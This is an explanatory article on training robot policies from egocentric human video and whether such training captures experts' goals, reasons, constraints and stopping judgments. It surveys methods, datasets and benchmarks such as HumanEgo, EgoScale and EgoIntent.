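# Can robots learn an expert's intent, not just the motions, from first-person video?

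## What does it mean to learn intent rather than motion?

Engineers can train robots on first-person video of people at work, which they often call *egocentric* video. A worker wears a small camera on the head while doing an ordinary job, such as sewing a hem or wiring a socket. The camera films roughly what the worker sees, usually with both hands in view. Each recording is a demonstration of a task, and with enough demonstrations a robot can learn to reproduce much of the behaviour in them.

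Training a robot on first-person video clearly preserves the worker's movements. It is less clear whether it preserves the worker's intent, which includes what the movements were for and what would have made the worker stop. Many movements in skilled work are right on one day and dangerous on the next, even though they can look the same on both.

The question has become pressing because the collections have grown so fast. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) traces much of AI's recent advance to vast amounts of training data, and manual work has no equivalent of the web's text. Recording robots directly is slow: DROID, a well-known set of robot demonstrations, took 50 people twelve months to reach 350 hours. Recording people with head cameras is quicker. Ego4D, a 2022 research collection of daily life, has 3,670 hours from 931 wearers, and the company Build AI has since released 100,405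 hours of manual labour. *HubEgo-100K* (Amirian, Sprecher and colleagues, 2026) lists these figures and adds 10,124 hours of trade, craft and service work by 12,227 people. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026), written for the chip company NVIDIA, reports that the training data of the company's robot model GR00T 2 include 100,000 hours, or about fifty working years, from its open collection, Human-1M. The full collection is larger and goes only to NVIDIA's partners, according to the Chinese news report *英伟达扩展机器人平台，人形机器人参考平台计划明年初推出* (凤凰网, 2026). A blog post, *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data* (O’Shei, 2026), gives its size as a million hours.

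Variety matters as well as volume, because policies that learn by imitation perform poorly with places and objects outside their training data. Collectors therefore look for many workers in many workplaces. NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026) describes three men handing out GoPro cameras and smart glasses on the floor of a textile factory in Karur, in southern India. Shoba Kirubakaran, who has worked there for ten years, is packing yellow aprons into plastic. This is the third time someone has told her to wear a camera, and she says nobody explained why. Filming can also be a paid job in itself. *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) reports that the startup Memories.ai hires gig workers to record physical work and says three frontier AI laboratories are among its customers. Kirubakaran's camera films her hands and the aprons, so it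 captures what she checks for as she packs only if that changes what her hands do.

### How a robot copies

A robot's policy, written π, is the part of its software that chooses what to do next. It is a function, now usually a neural network, that takes an observation o, such as a camera image and the robot's joint positions, and returns an action a, such as moving the gripper two centimetres to the left. Engineers can train a policy by trial and error using a stated reward, a score for how well the robot does. Imitation learning uses demonstrations instead of a stated reward.

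Behavioural cloning is the simplest form of imitation learning. It treats every instant of a demonstration as a question with a known answer: given what the expert saw, what did the expert do? Training then minimises the average error between the policy's answer and the expert's:

L(π) = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖π(oᵢ) − aᵢ‖²

Here N is the number of recorded instants, oᵢ is the observation at instant i and aᵢ is the expert's action there. If the expert's hand moved five centimetres to the right and the policy predicts three, the error is two and the squared error is four. The training program adjusts the network's weights, over and over, until the average is small. (A head camera records no robot commands, so engineers have to estimate the actions from the movement of the hands.)

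This formula contains only observations and actions. It has no term for why the expert acted, so a policy could bring the loss to zero whether or not it represents a purpose internally. The formula also measures error as distance, so a one-centimetre slip adds the same amount to the loss beside a pile of aprons as it does beside a live terminal.

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a policy built from a vision-language model, a network already trained on large amounts of images and text. Its builders train that network further until it accepts images and a written instruction, such as "replace the socket", and returns robot actions. The instruction matters here because it adds a goal to the observation.

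Policies that learn from demonstrations can be very capable. Docca reports that GR00T 2 reached an average success rate of 71 per cent across 50 tasks after one demonstration of each, and 95 per cent after five. But this rate measures only whether the robot finished the task, so it doesn't show whether the robot would have known when to stop if it had needed to.

### What lies behind a movement

Suppose an electrician opens a junction box, touches a meter's probes to the terminals, reads zero volts, and then grips the wires with bare fingers. A company films electricians doing this a thousand times, always with the power switched off beforehand. The meter reads zero in every recording, so the videos never show that the electrician would leave the wires alone if it showed a voltage.

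Intent here means the goal behind the electrician's movements, the reason for the method, the constraints, and the judgment of when to stop.

The goal is what the work should bring about, in this case a working socket. Goals are often the easiest part to recover, since the last frames show the finished socket. O'Shei writes that images of hands handling objects "show intent and affordances" (affordances are the uses that an object offers to a hand), and this is often true for goals of this sort. But the same movement can serve different goals. An electrician may put the same probes on the same terminals to find out why a lamp is dark or to check that the wires are safe to touch. A zero reading indicates a fault in the first case and safety in the second.

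An expert has a reason for choosing one method over others. An electrician checking that the power is off could trust the label on the switch, but uses a meter because labels are sometimes wrong and somebody may have turned the power back on. Someone who probes the terminals out of habit, without knowing why, makes the same movement. The reason becomes visible only when circumstances change, because it determines which substitutes would work. A different kind of voltage tester might work, but tapping the terminals with a screwdriver would not, even though it looks much closer to the original on camera.

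A constraint is something the worker will not do whatever the goal, here touching a conductor that may be live. In a recording, a constraint appears as the absence of a movement, so footage of a careful electrician can look identical to footage of a careless one whose circuits happened to be dead.

The judgment of when to stop or change course is harder still to film. If the electrician's tester reads 230 volts, the ordinary mains voltage in Europe, the job stops until the electrician has found the right switch and tested again. A thousand recordings of jobs that went smoothly may never show this response, even if every electrician in them was ready to make it. Short recordings make this worse. The median contributor to HubEgo-100K filmed about 21 minutes of work, which leaves little time for anything unusual to happen. Data preparation can remove more of these moments. Amirian and colleagues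 keep only the segments in which a worker's hands perform the named task, and they cut every long stretch without hands. That suits training in manipulation, but it would tend to remove footage of an electrician lowering the probes and walking off to the fuse box.

Suppose a robot faces a box at 230 volts. If it has learned only the motions, it knows to touch the probes to the terminals, pause briefly and then put its fingers on the wires. The box looks as it did in training apart from a few digits on a small display, so the robot reaches for the wires. If it has learned the intent, it removes the probes, leaves the wires alone, switches off the supply and tests again before touching anything.

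A policy trained on these recordings won't necessarily make the copier's mistake. One policy might reach for the wires after any probing, and another only after a reading of zero. On a thousand recordings where every reading is zero, the two make the same predictions and have the same loss, so training could produce either one.

Trainers of real robots meet milder versions of this problem. Objectways, a company in Karur, sells first-person recordings to AI developers. One of its employees, Rajeshkumar Ramaswamy, told NPR that many people in India eat from stainless steel plates, and that a robot that learned its grip from steel could crush a ceramic plate. A person can grip a steel plate hard because steel tolerates it, but the recording doesn't include that reason. Objectways also pays Americans to film their own housework, which adds American kitchens to the data. More filming is a reasonable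 remedy when the missing case is cheap and safe to film.

Written labels do not necessarily supply what the video leaves out. Amirian and colleagues publish an example video of nearly fifteen minutes at a watchmaker's bench, with a machine-generated text that begins "Test the watch movement with meter probes and sort cleaned parts." The text also names the parts and tools, and other labels give the type of action, the setting and the difficulty. Neither the text nor the labels include the meter reading at which the watchmaker should put the movement aside.

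### The hidden state

Probability notation makes the difference between the two learners more exact. Let z stand for whatever in the expert's mind bears on the next action and does not appear in the observation. Then

p(a|o) = ∫ p(a|o,z) p(z|o) dz

*HumanCOIN* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to motivate a dataset that adds bodily signals to first-person video. Its z is the operator's whole task-relevant state, including how heavy they expect a cup to be, so it covers somewhat more than the four parts of intent above.

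The left-hand side is the probability that an expert who sees o will do a. On the right, p(z|o) is the probability that an expert who sees o is in the hidden state z, and p(a|o,z) is the probability that an expert in that state does a. The integral sums their product over all possible states. Behavioural cloning learns only the left-hand side, so it never has to separate the two factors on the right, and many different pairs of factors give the same total.

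Suppose that two wires lie ten centimetres apart in an open box. In 70 of 100 recordings, the electrician is replacing a socket and reaches for the left wire. In the other 30, the electrician is removing a lamp and reaches for the right wire. Just before the reach, all 100 images look alike, so the probability of a reach to the left given the image is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. Each electrician knew which wire to take, so this figure describes only the recordings as a group. A policy that reproduces it will take the wrong wire on 30 per cent of socket jobs and 70 per cent of lamp jobs. A policy that minimises the average squared error will predict the mean position, which sends the hand to a point three centimetres from the left wire, where there is no wire to grasp.

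Averaging over the intent z removes the link between a reason and the action that follows from it. An engineer who knows that today's job is the lamp has no way to give the policy that information. Failures also become hard to diagnose because, as Wu and colleagues point out, nobody can tell whether the policy had the wrong target, applied the wrong force or missed a sign of error.

One reply is to put more into o. A written instruction would settle the case of the two wires, which is much of the appeal of VLAs, and earlier frames or depth measurements can also help. The empirical question, as Wu and colleagues put it, is whether z carries information about the action a beyond what o already holds. For the two wires, it doesn't once o includes a good instruction. For much skilled work it probably does, because the expert is also acting on something a colleague mentioned that morning, or on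 the memory of a similar box that turned out to have two supplies.

A richer observation o helps little in the meter example. Every one of those recordings has the same hidden state, "dead, safe to touch", so p(z|o) puts all its weight there and the integral reduces to a single term. The term for "live" has zero weight, so the left-hand side would be the same whether the action in that term were reaching, withdrawing or freezing. A VLA may get the missing knowledge from its pretrained model, whose training text very likely covers what a voltage test is for. But the recordings don't train the arm to use that knowledge, and when the meter reads 230 volts, the robot needs the "live" term, which had no weight in training.

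## How does first-person video become robot behaviour?

Video from a head camera contains no motor commands, and it shows a human body rather than the robot's. A person picks up a cup with five soft fingers, while many robots have a gripper with two jaws. The wearer's camera turns with the head, while the robot's may be fixed above a table. The wearer can also feel how hard the fingers press and whether the cup has begun to slip, but the video records neither. Researchers call these differences in body, viewpoint and sensing the embodiment gap.

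A robot often can't repeat a worker's movement exactly, and what it can safely change depends on what the worker was trying to do. A gripper that can't hold a meter probe like a pencil may hold it another way, as long as the tip still touches the terminal. In practice, engineers usually decide in advance which features of a movement the robot should keep, and they apply the same choice to every task.

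### Four routes across the gap

*From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the methods and sorts them into four routes by what each takes from the video.

The most literal approach converts a recording of a person into a recording of a robot. Software estimates the position of the hand's joints in every frame and corrects for camera movement. It then looks for robot joint angles that put the gripper in the matching place without bending any joint too far, a step called retargeting. Some systems also edit the images, replacing the human arm with a drawn robot arm. This produces images paired with robot actions, which can be used for behavioural cloning. The conversion loses whatever the robot's hand cannot reproduce, and the video never recorded force or friction, so a robot following a retargeted path can stay within its joint limits and still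 drop the object it is holding. A few of these systems have worked without any robot demonstrations, though they may need other measurements, such as a three-dimensional scan of the robot's workspace. Others use the converted video for pretraining and then adapt the policy on robot data.

A second route extracts only selected facts from the video. When someone opens a drawer, software might record where the fingers touched the handle, the path the drawer followed, and an estimate of how close the task is to completion at each moment. The software discards most of the hand's motion, which helps when the robot's hand is very different from a person's. The robot then needs a planner, some demonstrations or a period of practice to find movements that produce the same contact and path.

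Progress estimates are the closest thing on this route to an explicit goal, because a robot can use them as a reward. But software usually infers them from how the scene looks or how much time has passed. Wang, Wu and colleagues note that a pause adds time without progress, and that recovering from a mistake may mean undoing earlier steps. By such a measure, an electrician who reads 230 volts and walks back to the fuse box could appear to be moving backwards in the task. A policy trained on a faulty score may also learn to score highly without finishing the task.

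Engineers can instead use the video only to train the robot's vision. They use the footage to train an encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers, on tasks such as filling in hidden patches of a frame or matching a clip to its caption. They then often freeze the encoder and train a policy on its output. This keeps information about objects, hands and the stages of a task but discards the actions, so the policy has to learn every action from robot demonstrations. The encoder can also miss details that matter for control. For example, one trained on captions may recognise a cup but not distinguish picking it up from pushing it.

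The last route creates a substitute for the missing actions. One network compares two frames and compresses the change between them into a short code, called a latent action. Another network has to reconstruct the later frame from the earlier frame and the code, so the code has to carry information about what happened. Related systems skip the code and learn to predict what the camera will show next. Engineers usually need robot data to connect these codes or predictions to motor commands. The codes can capture anything that changes the picture, including a turn of the wearer's head. They capture almost nothing about a firmer grip on a rigid cup, because it barely changes the picture.

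The choice of footage matters a good deal for this last approach. *Ego Guidance* (2026) describes a policy that learns from human video by predicting features of a future frame, but learns actions only from robot data. For the simulated tests, it trained on 230 hours of robot recordings alongside the video, and was then fine-tuned on further demonstrations. Under unfamiliar conditions in these tests, adding raw Ego4D video made the policy worse than training on the robot recordings alone, while adding only the quarter of Ego4D with a steady camera and visible hands made it better.

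### HumanEgo, from glasses to gripper

*HumanEgo* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that needs no robot demonstrations, so it is a good example of what a robot can learn from video alone. The system converts hand movements literally and combines them with selected facts about objects.

A person puts on Meta's Aria research glasses, which have several cameras and motion sensors, and performs a task such as moving a croissant to a plate. At the start of each demonstration, the person looks around for about a second while nothing in the scene moves. The slightly different views let the software triangulate where the croissant and the plate are. The glasses' own software tracks 21 points on each hand. HumanEgo reduces each hand to an imaginary gripper that is either open or closed and is located midway between the tips of the thumb and index finger. Once the hand closes on an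 object, the software treats the object as moving with it, because the fingers now hide the object from the camera.

The software then describes every hand and object with 29 numbers. One number gives the type of thing and another the state of the grip. Nine give its position and orientation in the scene, and the remaining eighteen give the positions and orientations of the two hands relative to it. Wang, He and colleagues call this description an interaction-centric token. If the croissant and the hand both move ten centimetres to the left, the numbers that relate them stay the same. The policy receives these tokens together with an image in which software has replaced the human arm with a drawn gripper.

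The policy produces its movements by flow matching, a method that turns random noise into a plausible action in small steps. During training, the software draws a random value x₀, takes the recorded action x₁, and picks a point between them:

xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + t·x₁, with t between 0 and 1

The network sees xₜ, t and the scene s, and has to predict the direction from the noise to the action. Leaving out some weights, its loss is

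L = ‖v(xₜ, t, s) − (x₁ − x₀)‖²

If the noise is 2 and the recorded hand position is 10, the halfway point is 6 and the correct prediction is 8, the difference between the hand position and the noise. On the robot, the policy starts from fresh noise and follows its predicted directions to reach an action.

Flow matching avoids one failure of ordinary squared error. In the earlier two-wire example, a flow-matching policy would reach for one wire or the other, depending on the starting noise, rather than the empty space between them. It would still reach for the left wire about 70 per cent of the time, regardless of the job.

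Wang, He and colleagues also train the network to predict the object's future path, the traces that hands and objects will make across the image, and the tokens several steps ahead. With 15 minutes of video, adding all three predictions raised the success rate on one task by 25 percentage points.

Wang, He and colleagues tested HumanEgo on four tasks, with 40 trials of each. The robot served a croissant, restacked three cups, watered flowers with a pull-out tap and turned the crank of an adjustable table. It succeeded in an average of 92.5 per cent of trials after training on 30 minutes of human video per task, and 75 per cent after training on 15 minutes. Five other methods trained on the same 30 minutes of video averaged between 1.9 and 45 per cent. A standard imitation policy trained on 30 minutes of robot demonstrations reached 51.2 per cent, but part of that difference comes from HumanEgo's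 better policy design. To isolate the effect of the training data, the researchers also trained HumanEgo's policy on 30 minutes of robot demonstrations of the croissant task. It reached 65 per cent, compared with 95 per cent from human video. People work faster with their own hands than through a remote-controlled robot, so 30 minutes of human video contains more demonstrations, and these were also more varied.

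The tokens account for most of the success. On the flower task, a policy given only the raw human images succeeded in 7.5 per cent of trials. A policy given images of an actual robot, which remove the visual difference completely, succeeded in only 32.5 per cent. Adding the tokens to the raw human images raised the success rate to 85 per cent, and the full system reached 95 per cent.

### More than motion, less than intent

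HumanEgo's geometry captures more than motion because it records what a movement is directed at. A copied arm path would put the croissant down wherever the plate used to be. A policy that uses the hand's position relative to the plate can still put the croissant on the plate after the plate moves, and HumanEgo did so across a wide range of positions and at new table heights. It also ran on three makes of robot arm without retraining. The target of a movement is part of the expert's goal, and HumanEgo learned it from very little footage.

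But two situations can share the same geometry and call for different actions. In the meter example, the probes, terminals and hands are in the same positions at 0 volts and at 230 volts, so their tokens are identical. The image could still show the digits on the display, but the policy would learn to use them only if they had affected what the demonstrator did. HumanEgo also records grip only as open or closed, so a steel plate and a ceramic one lead to the same command, although a person may grip the steel much harder.

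In the crank task, a robot can perform the action perfectly without achieving its purpose. People turn a table's crank until the table is at the height they want. HumanEgo's robot succeeds if it completes three full turns without letting go, whatever height that produces. This criterion describes only the movement, and the video doesn't record the height the person wanted.

Some papers in this field use the word "intention" for this kind of information. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Human-Intention Priors from Large-Scale Human Demonstrations for Robotic Manipulation*, built a policy with a component they call an intention expert. Its training target at each instant is 67 numbers, seven for the wrist and sixty for the finger joints. Such a component can learn how people tend to shape their hands around a tool, which is useful to a robot, but it learns about their reasons only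 to the extent that those reasons change the shape of the hand.

### What happens with more video

HumanEgo trains a new policy for each task, but the industry is betting more on a single model trained on a very wide range of human work. *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) trained a VLA on 20,854 hours of first-person video covering more than 6,000 tasks. Most of the video came from ordinary head cameras, so the hand positions are noisy estimates. For greater precision, *EgoScale* also used 829 hours of tabletop tasks from *EgoDex* (Hoque, Huang and colleagues, 2025), recorded with a headset that tracks every joint of both hands.

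The robot still needed data of its own. After training the policy on the video, Zheng and colleagues trained it on 344 tabletop tasks that both people and robots performed in matching scenes, using about 50 hours of human recordings and four hours of robot recordings. They then trained it on 100 robot demonstrations of each test task, or 20 for the easiest. The five test tasks were rolling a shirt, sorting cards, moving fruit with tongs, unscrewing a bottle cap and transferring liquid with a syringe. Average success was 54 per cent higher than for the same kind of policy without any pretraining.

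To measure the effect of video alone, Zheng and colleagues skipped the matched stage and varied the hours from 1,000 to 20,000. The error in predicting people's hand movements followed an almost perfect line:

L = 0.024 − 0.003 ln(D)

Here L is the mean squared error on videos not used in training, and D is the amount of training video. (The paper defines D in hours, but the error would then be negative above about 3,000 hours, so D must be in thousands of hours.) Each doubling of the training video lowers the error by about 0.002. Over the same range, the robot's average task-completion score rose from 0.30 to 0.71, with no sign of levelling off. The line is fitted to only five dataset sizes, but it gives companies a reason to expect that the next 20,000 hours will help too.

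Human video does not help every policy, however. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues tested how much robot experience a model needs before it can use the video. They prepared versions of the VLA π0.5 whose pretraining covered 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of the variety in their robot data, and one more whose pretraining also included data from other kinds of robot. They then trained each version further on robot demonstrations of similar tasks, once without human video and once with it. The video was only 14 hours long and showed things missing from the robot demonstrations, including a new home, new objects and a new way of packing eggs.

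The human video brought large gains to models given 75 or 100 per cent of the pretraining, but no benefit to those given 0 or 25 per cent. With the full pretraining, it raised success at tidying a spice rack in an unfamiliar home from 32 to 71 per cent and at tidying a dresser from 25 to 50 per cent, while the score for clearing a table of new objects rose from 53 to 63. Kareer and colleagues also compared the models' internal representations of human and robot recordings. These formed separate clusters in models with little pretraining and overlapped more as the pretraining became more varied, which suggests that the model had begun to represent a hand and a gripper as versions of the same thing.

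The difference between human and robot bodies matters more for walking robots. Shi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking In-the-Wild Loco-Manipulation with Robot-Free Egocentric Demonstration*, trained a Unitree G1 humanoid to place a pillow on a bed, throw away rubbish, carry a toy between tables and load a shopping cart. Operators recorded the robot only in a laboratory, while people recorded themselves in places where such a robot might work. Because the wearers' cameras sat higher than the robot's, Shi and colleagues redrew the images from the robot's height. In settings missing from the robot data, the policy trained on both sources performed 51 per cent better than one trained on robot data alone. Variety in the human recordings again helped. Training on 100 robot demonstrations and 300 human ones from three scenes produced a score of 82.5 per cent in a completely new scene, compared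 with 57.5 per cent for robot data alone. Fine wrist rotation remained hard to transfer, because the images don't show clearly how a hand's orientation should map onto a gripper's.

The benefit also depends on how well the human recordings match the robot's work. Punamiya, Kareer and colleagues repeated the *EgoVerse* experiments on three robots in different laboratories, with roughly 150 to 300 robot demonstrations per task. Human video improved performance by up to 30 per cent. But eight hours of varied video helped little unless training also included human demonstrations closely matched to the robot's task and setting. Two hours of these demonstrations were enough.

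One of the three robots got worse at packing groceries. Punamiya and colleagues suspect that its body had forced its operators to pack differently from the way shown in the human video. If they are right, the robot learned from the video a method that did not suit it, when it needed to learn the method's purpose.

### The case for absorbing goals with scale

Optimists can read these results as a sign that robots will learn goals once they have enough data. Language models train largely by predicting the next word, and they learn a great deal about what people mean because meaning helps with the prediction. Similarly, a model should predict a hand's next movement more easily if it has worked out what the person is trying to do. Kareer and colleagues note that larger language models can learn from kinds of data that smaller ones cannot use, and they expect robots' use of human video to keep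 improving in the same way as pretraining becomes more varied.

Their egg experiment is the best evidence for this view. The robot demonstrations showed eggs going into cartons in no particular order, and only the human video showed people sorting them by colour. The robot put 57 per cent of the eggs in the right carton without the video, which is close to chance, and 78 per cent with it. More robot pretraining alone did not produce the sorting. The robot already knew how to pick up and put down an egg, so it had learned something about the purpose of the task from watching people.

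The robot could sort the eggs by colour because the recordings showed each egg's colour and the carton a person put it in. But the score doesn't show whether the robot learned to keep colours apart or learned which carton each colour goes in. Testing it with an egg of a third colour would help distinguish the two.

The optimists' case is weaker for constraints that nobody in the footage had occasion to act on. A larger collection may well include some electricians who found a live circuit and stopped, and a model with good general knowledge might need only a few such examples. But the training loss is an average over all the footage, so a policy could predict thousands of hours of ordinary work extremely well and get those few moments wrong with almost no effect on the loss. The steady fall in EgoScale's error is therefore good evidence that a policy learns common goals, but weak evidence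 that it learns rare reasons to stop.

### What the success rates measure

Most of these scores measure whether the robot achieved a chosen result, or how far it got. In HumanEgo's croissant task, a trial succeeds if the croissant ends up on the plate, in any orientation. This is a fair test of whether the robot achieved the visible goal, and a much better test than comparing arm movements. EgoScale's completion scores give partial credit. A robot that grips a bottle and turns the cap three times without removing it scores 0.6, so an average of 0.71 doesn't mean that 71 per cent of trials succeeded.

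Success can also depend on what else is in view. In *Ego Guidance*, the robot moved a cucumber from one plate to another in nine trials out of ten, but in only five after the testers placed a carrot beside it. HumanEgo still performed well when its testers added distracting objects, so not every system has this weakness. Neither test puts the person's goal in conflict with a familiar scene, a problem the Imitator Game benchmark addresses.

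The syringe task comes closest to work in which a mistake could hurt someone. Zheng and colleagues award points for picking up the syringe, aiming at the first tube, drawing liquid, aiming at the second tube, injecting, letting go and throwing the syringe away. The points don't depend on how much liquid the robot transfers or whether it is the right liquid. A robot that picked up the syringe but stopped because the first tube had the wrong label would score 0.1 out of 1.

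## What does a head camera show and miss of skilled work?

A recording of an electrician replacing a socket shows hand movements, but it also gives clues to their purpose. One clue is the order of the steps. If hundreds of electricians all test the terminals before loosening a screw, the test probably has to come first, although the order alone doesn't explain why. Another clue is what changed. If a cracked faceplate came off and an intact one went on, the job was probably to replace the cracked one. Pauses are harder to interpret. An electrician who stops for four seconds with a wire in one hand may be checking its colour, waiting for a colleague or thinking about something unrelated.

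Because the camera moves with the head, it also records where the wearer turned to look. People lean in to read a small label or bend sideways to see behind a pipe, often before they use their hands. These movements are some of the best evidence in the footage of what a worker wanted to find out.

### Moving the head to see

*LIME* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) used camera movements in first-person video to teach robots where to point a camera. The researchers worked out how the camera had moved between pairs of frames. A vision-language model then looked at both frames and suggested several plausible reasons for the movement, such as inspecting an object or revealing something hidden. This produced about three million examples, from which LIME learned to predict where the camera should go next, given one image and a written intent.

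Sun and colleagues tested LIME on 425 cases in photorealistic models of indoor scenes. It reached a view that satisfied the written intent in 47.7 per cent of cases, compared with 24.3 per cent for the best of four other methods. They also tested it on a simulated robot arm whose wrist camera could see only part of the object it needed. The VLA π0.5 completed 26 per cent of 50 trials on its own, and 74 per cent when LIME first moved the camera once in response to an instruction to look for the object.

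So ordinary video contains useful information about how people move in order to see. But the reasons in LIME's training data are guesses that a model generated afterwards, using footage that included the wearer's new view. Suppose an electrician leans in to look for scorch marks and finds none. The frames from before and after both show clean plastic, so the model might produce "inspect the terminal", but nothing in the frames indicates that the electrician was worried about overheating. The footage also came from room tours and everyday activity, which involve fewer specialised checks than a trade does.

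In *ActiveScale*, Zhou, Pang and colleagues (2026) treated head movements as actions to copy, without using stated reasons for them. They mounted a camera on a third robot arm so the robot could change its view while its other two arms worked. They trained a version of π0.5 on more than 1,000 hours of human and robot data, using the human head movements as examples of how to move the camera. They then trained it on 150 robot demonstrations of each test task. The five tasks included taking a bottle out of a backpack and fetching an object from under a table. Over 20 trials of each task, the new system succeeded 70 per cent of the time on average, compared with 30 per cent for the original π0.5 trained on the same demonstrations. On the table task, the original sometimes stalled without trying to grasp anything, while the new system redirected its camera and found the object.

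Human video accounts for only part of that gain, because the new system also keeps earlier frames and estimates the camera's position in each. Zhou and colleagues separately tested the training stage that included human video and found that it helped overall, but by different amounts on different tasks. When the robot had to put a vegetable in a pot and put the lid on, the extra training improved how it placed the lid but did not change the success rate.

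This kind of training could teach a robot to bring a meter's display into view before it touches a wire. That would be progress, because a robot can't respond to a reading it hasn't seen. But it would still have to learn which readings mean it should stop working.

### Naming the wearer's goal

Researchers have also tested how much of the wearer's purpose a viewer can infer from first-person video. In *EgoToM*, Li, Veerabadran and colleagues (2025) wrote multiple-choice questions about Ego4D clips, asking for the wearer's goal, what the wearer believed at that moment, and what the wearer did next. In *Video-Only ToM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested more models on the same questions and collected the scores below. The last column gives the score of the best unmodified model using video alone.

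| What the viewer had to name | Guessing | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 33% | 88% | 87% |
| Belief | 25% | 72% | 47% |
| Next actions | 25% | 78% | 42% |

The models do almost as well as people on goals but much worse on beliefs and actions. This is partly because Li and colleagues made the wrong answers to the belief and action questions fit the wearer's true goal, so knowing the goal doesn't help to rule them out. Similarly, a robot's trainers may know that the job is to replace a socket but still need to know whether the electrician thinks the circuit is dead. Liu and colleagues adjusted the models' internal processing so that it relied more on the images and on the right kind of reasoning. This raised one model's score on beliefs from 36 to 42 per cent, which is still far below the human score.

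A language model wrote the correct answers from written descriptions of the video, which included what the wearer did later. Nobody asked the wearers what they had been thinking. A high score therefore means an answer fits the wearer's later behaviour. If a wearer was ready to stop but never had to, the score can't reflect that.

In *Benchmarking Egocentric Multimodal Goal Inference for Assistive Wearable Agents*, Veerabadran, Xiao and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by choosing the goals in advance. They gave 348 people scripts to act out, such as sorting the recycling while wanting to know whether a certain item was recyclable. With four options to choose from, people identified the goal 93 per cent of the time and the best model 84 per cent. When models had to write the goal themselves, only 55 per cent of their answers were relevant. The models also had help from transcripts of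 speech and made-up calendar entries and messages. The scripts included cues to the goal, which a worker doing an ordinary job has no reason to provide.

Of these tests, *EgoIntent* (Pan, Wong and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to skilled work. It divides 32 Ego4D videos into 3,014 steps of at most ten seconds, about half of them filmed in workshops, garages, kitchens and gardens. Each clip ends just before the result of the step becomes visible. The viewer has to write what the person is trying to do, why the step matters to the larger procedure, and what will happen next. A language model scores these answers out of 100 by comparing them with answers that human annotators wrote. On a sample of 320 steps, people scored 70.7 on average and the best model scored 53.8.

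The models used the order of events surprisingly little. Pan and colleagues studied four of them more closely, and three did better with a single frame from the edge of the clip than with the whole clip in order. Adding the previous 15 seconds made three of the four worse. The models seem to have relied mostly on what was in view at one moment, such as a screwdriver touching a screw. In a long job, the purpose of a step is often to prepare for a later one, so video may contain information about goals that these models don't yet extract.

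In this benchmark, "why" also means only the role of a step, as when someone loosens a screw so that a cover will come off, and doesn't include the reasons behind an expert's choice of method. The best model scored higher on this question than on what the person was trying to do, perhaps because general knowledge of repairs is enough to answer it in many cases. But knowing the role of a voltage test doesn't explain why an electrician uses a meter instead of trusting the label on the switch. Pan and colleagues also had reviewers check that the visible clip supported each stated goal and reason. This is sensible for a fair test, but it means that we can't tell from the scores how many of a worker's reasons are invisible. Human viewers did often see more than one reasonable next action, in 32.8 per cent of the sampled steps.

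The survey *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video* (2026) concludes that current models identify visible objects more reliably than they interpret actions or intent, especially in long activities. The newest models may have narrowed these gaps, since several of the models tested now perform well below the best. But even a better model can recover an expert's reasons only if the video contains some evidence of them or the model can guess them from general knowledge.

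### What never reaches the camera

Touch is the most obvious thing a head camera misses. When an electrician tightens a terminal screw until it feels firm, the video shows the hand stop turning but not the resistance that made it stop.

A model can guess some information about touch from the picture. *Ego2Contact* (2026) describes a model that learned to predict touch from first-person video of people handling objects. The researchers then trained three versions of a robot policy, one with only zeros in place of touch data, one with touch predicted from video, and one with touch measured by a glove. All three had working touch sensors when the robot performed the tasks. Each version had ten trials on each of four tasks. The version trained with zeros succeeded 11 times, the one with predicted touch 18 times, and the one with measured touch 22 times. Predicted touch therefore provided much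 of the benefit of measured touch, although 40 trials per version are too few to say exactly how much it missed.

Touch measurements can help both in reconstructing what people did and in training the robot. In *Ego2Real* (2026), people wear touch-sensing gloves as well as a camera. Software uses the glove readings to correct its estimates of where the hands and objects were. The robot then practises by trial and error, with a reward for reproducing the human pattern of contact. Using touch at both stages raised the success rate. Such recordings are still scarce because every worker needs special gloves. *TouchScale* (2026) offers 500 hours of human vision and touch data, far less than the largest collections of ordinary video.

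A glove can capture part of an expert's judgment of when to stop. If every electrician stops turning the screw at about the same resistance, the recordings contain both the resistance and the stopping, and a policy can learn to connect them. In the earlier notation, the glove moves the resistance from the hidden state z into the observation o. Some laboratories record gaze or muscle activity for similar reasons.

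Workers also act on sounds and smells. A mechanic may stop a drill because its pitch has changed, and an electrician may open a second box because they smell hot plastic. A microphone would pick up the change in pitch, if the dataset keeps the audio. Neither a camera nor a microphone can pick up the smell, so in the recording the electrician seems to open the second box for no reason.

A worker's rejected options are harder to recover with any sensor. An electrician may glance at two connectors and pick up the larger one because the smaller one would overheat. The video shows the choice and perhaps the glance, but not the reason. If the electrician ruled out the smaller connector before opening the toolbox, the recording may contain no trace of that decision. Sensors also can't record how a worker would respond to situations that never arose. If the electrician never got a live reading during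 the recording, even a touch-sensing glove would not show how they would respond to one.

### What happens to the footage afterwards

The camera records some evidence of intent that engineers then remove when they prepare the data. For HubEgo-100K, Amirian and colleagues describe software that removes off-task segments, long stretches without hands, and whole recordings in which the hands are mostly out of view. Other software looks for children, other people's faces and private text, including documents, screens, bank cards and licence plates. If private text appears in two or more sampled frames in a row, the software cuts that passage with a margin of five seconds. If it appears in only one sampled frame, the software leaves out the whole segment. The release also has no sound.

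Each of these filters has a good reason behind it. A policy for robot hands learns little about movement from footage that shows no hands, and in *Ego Guidance*, unfiltered Ego4D video made a robot policy worse. Long stretches of walking or chatting also cost money to store and process. The privacy filters protect people who never agreed to appear in a public dataset, such as a customer whose address is on a work order. Removing the sound protects anyone talking nearby.

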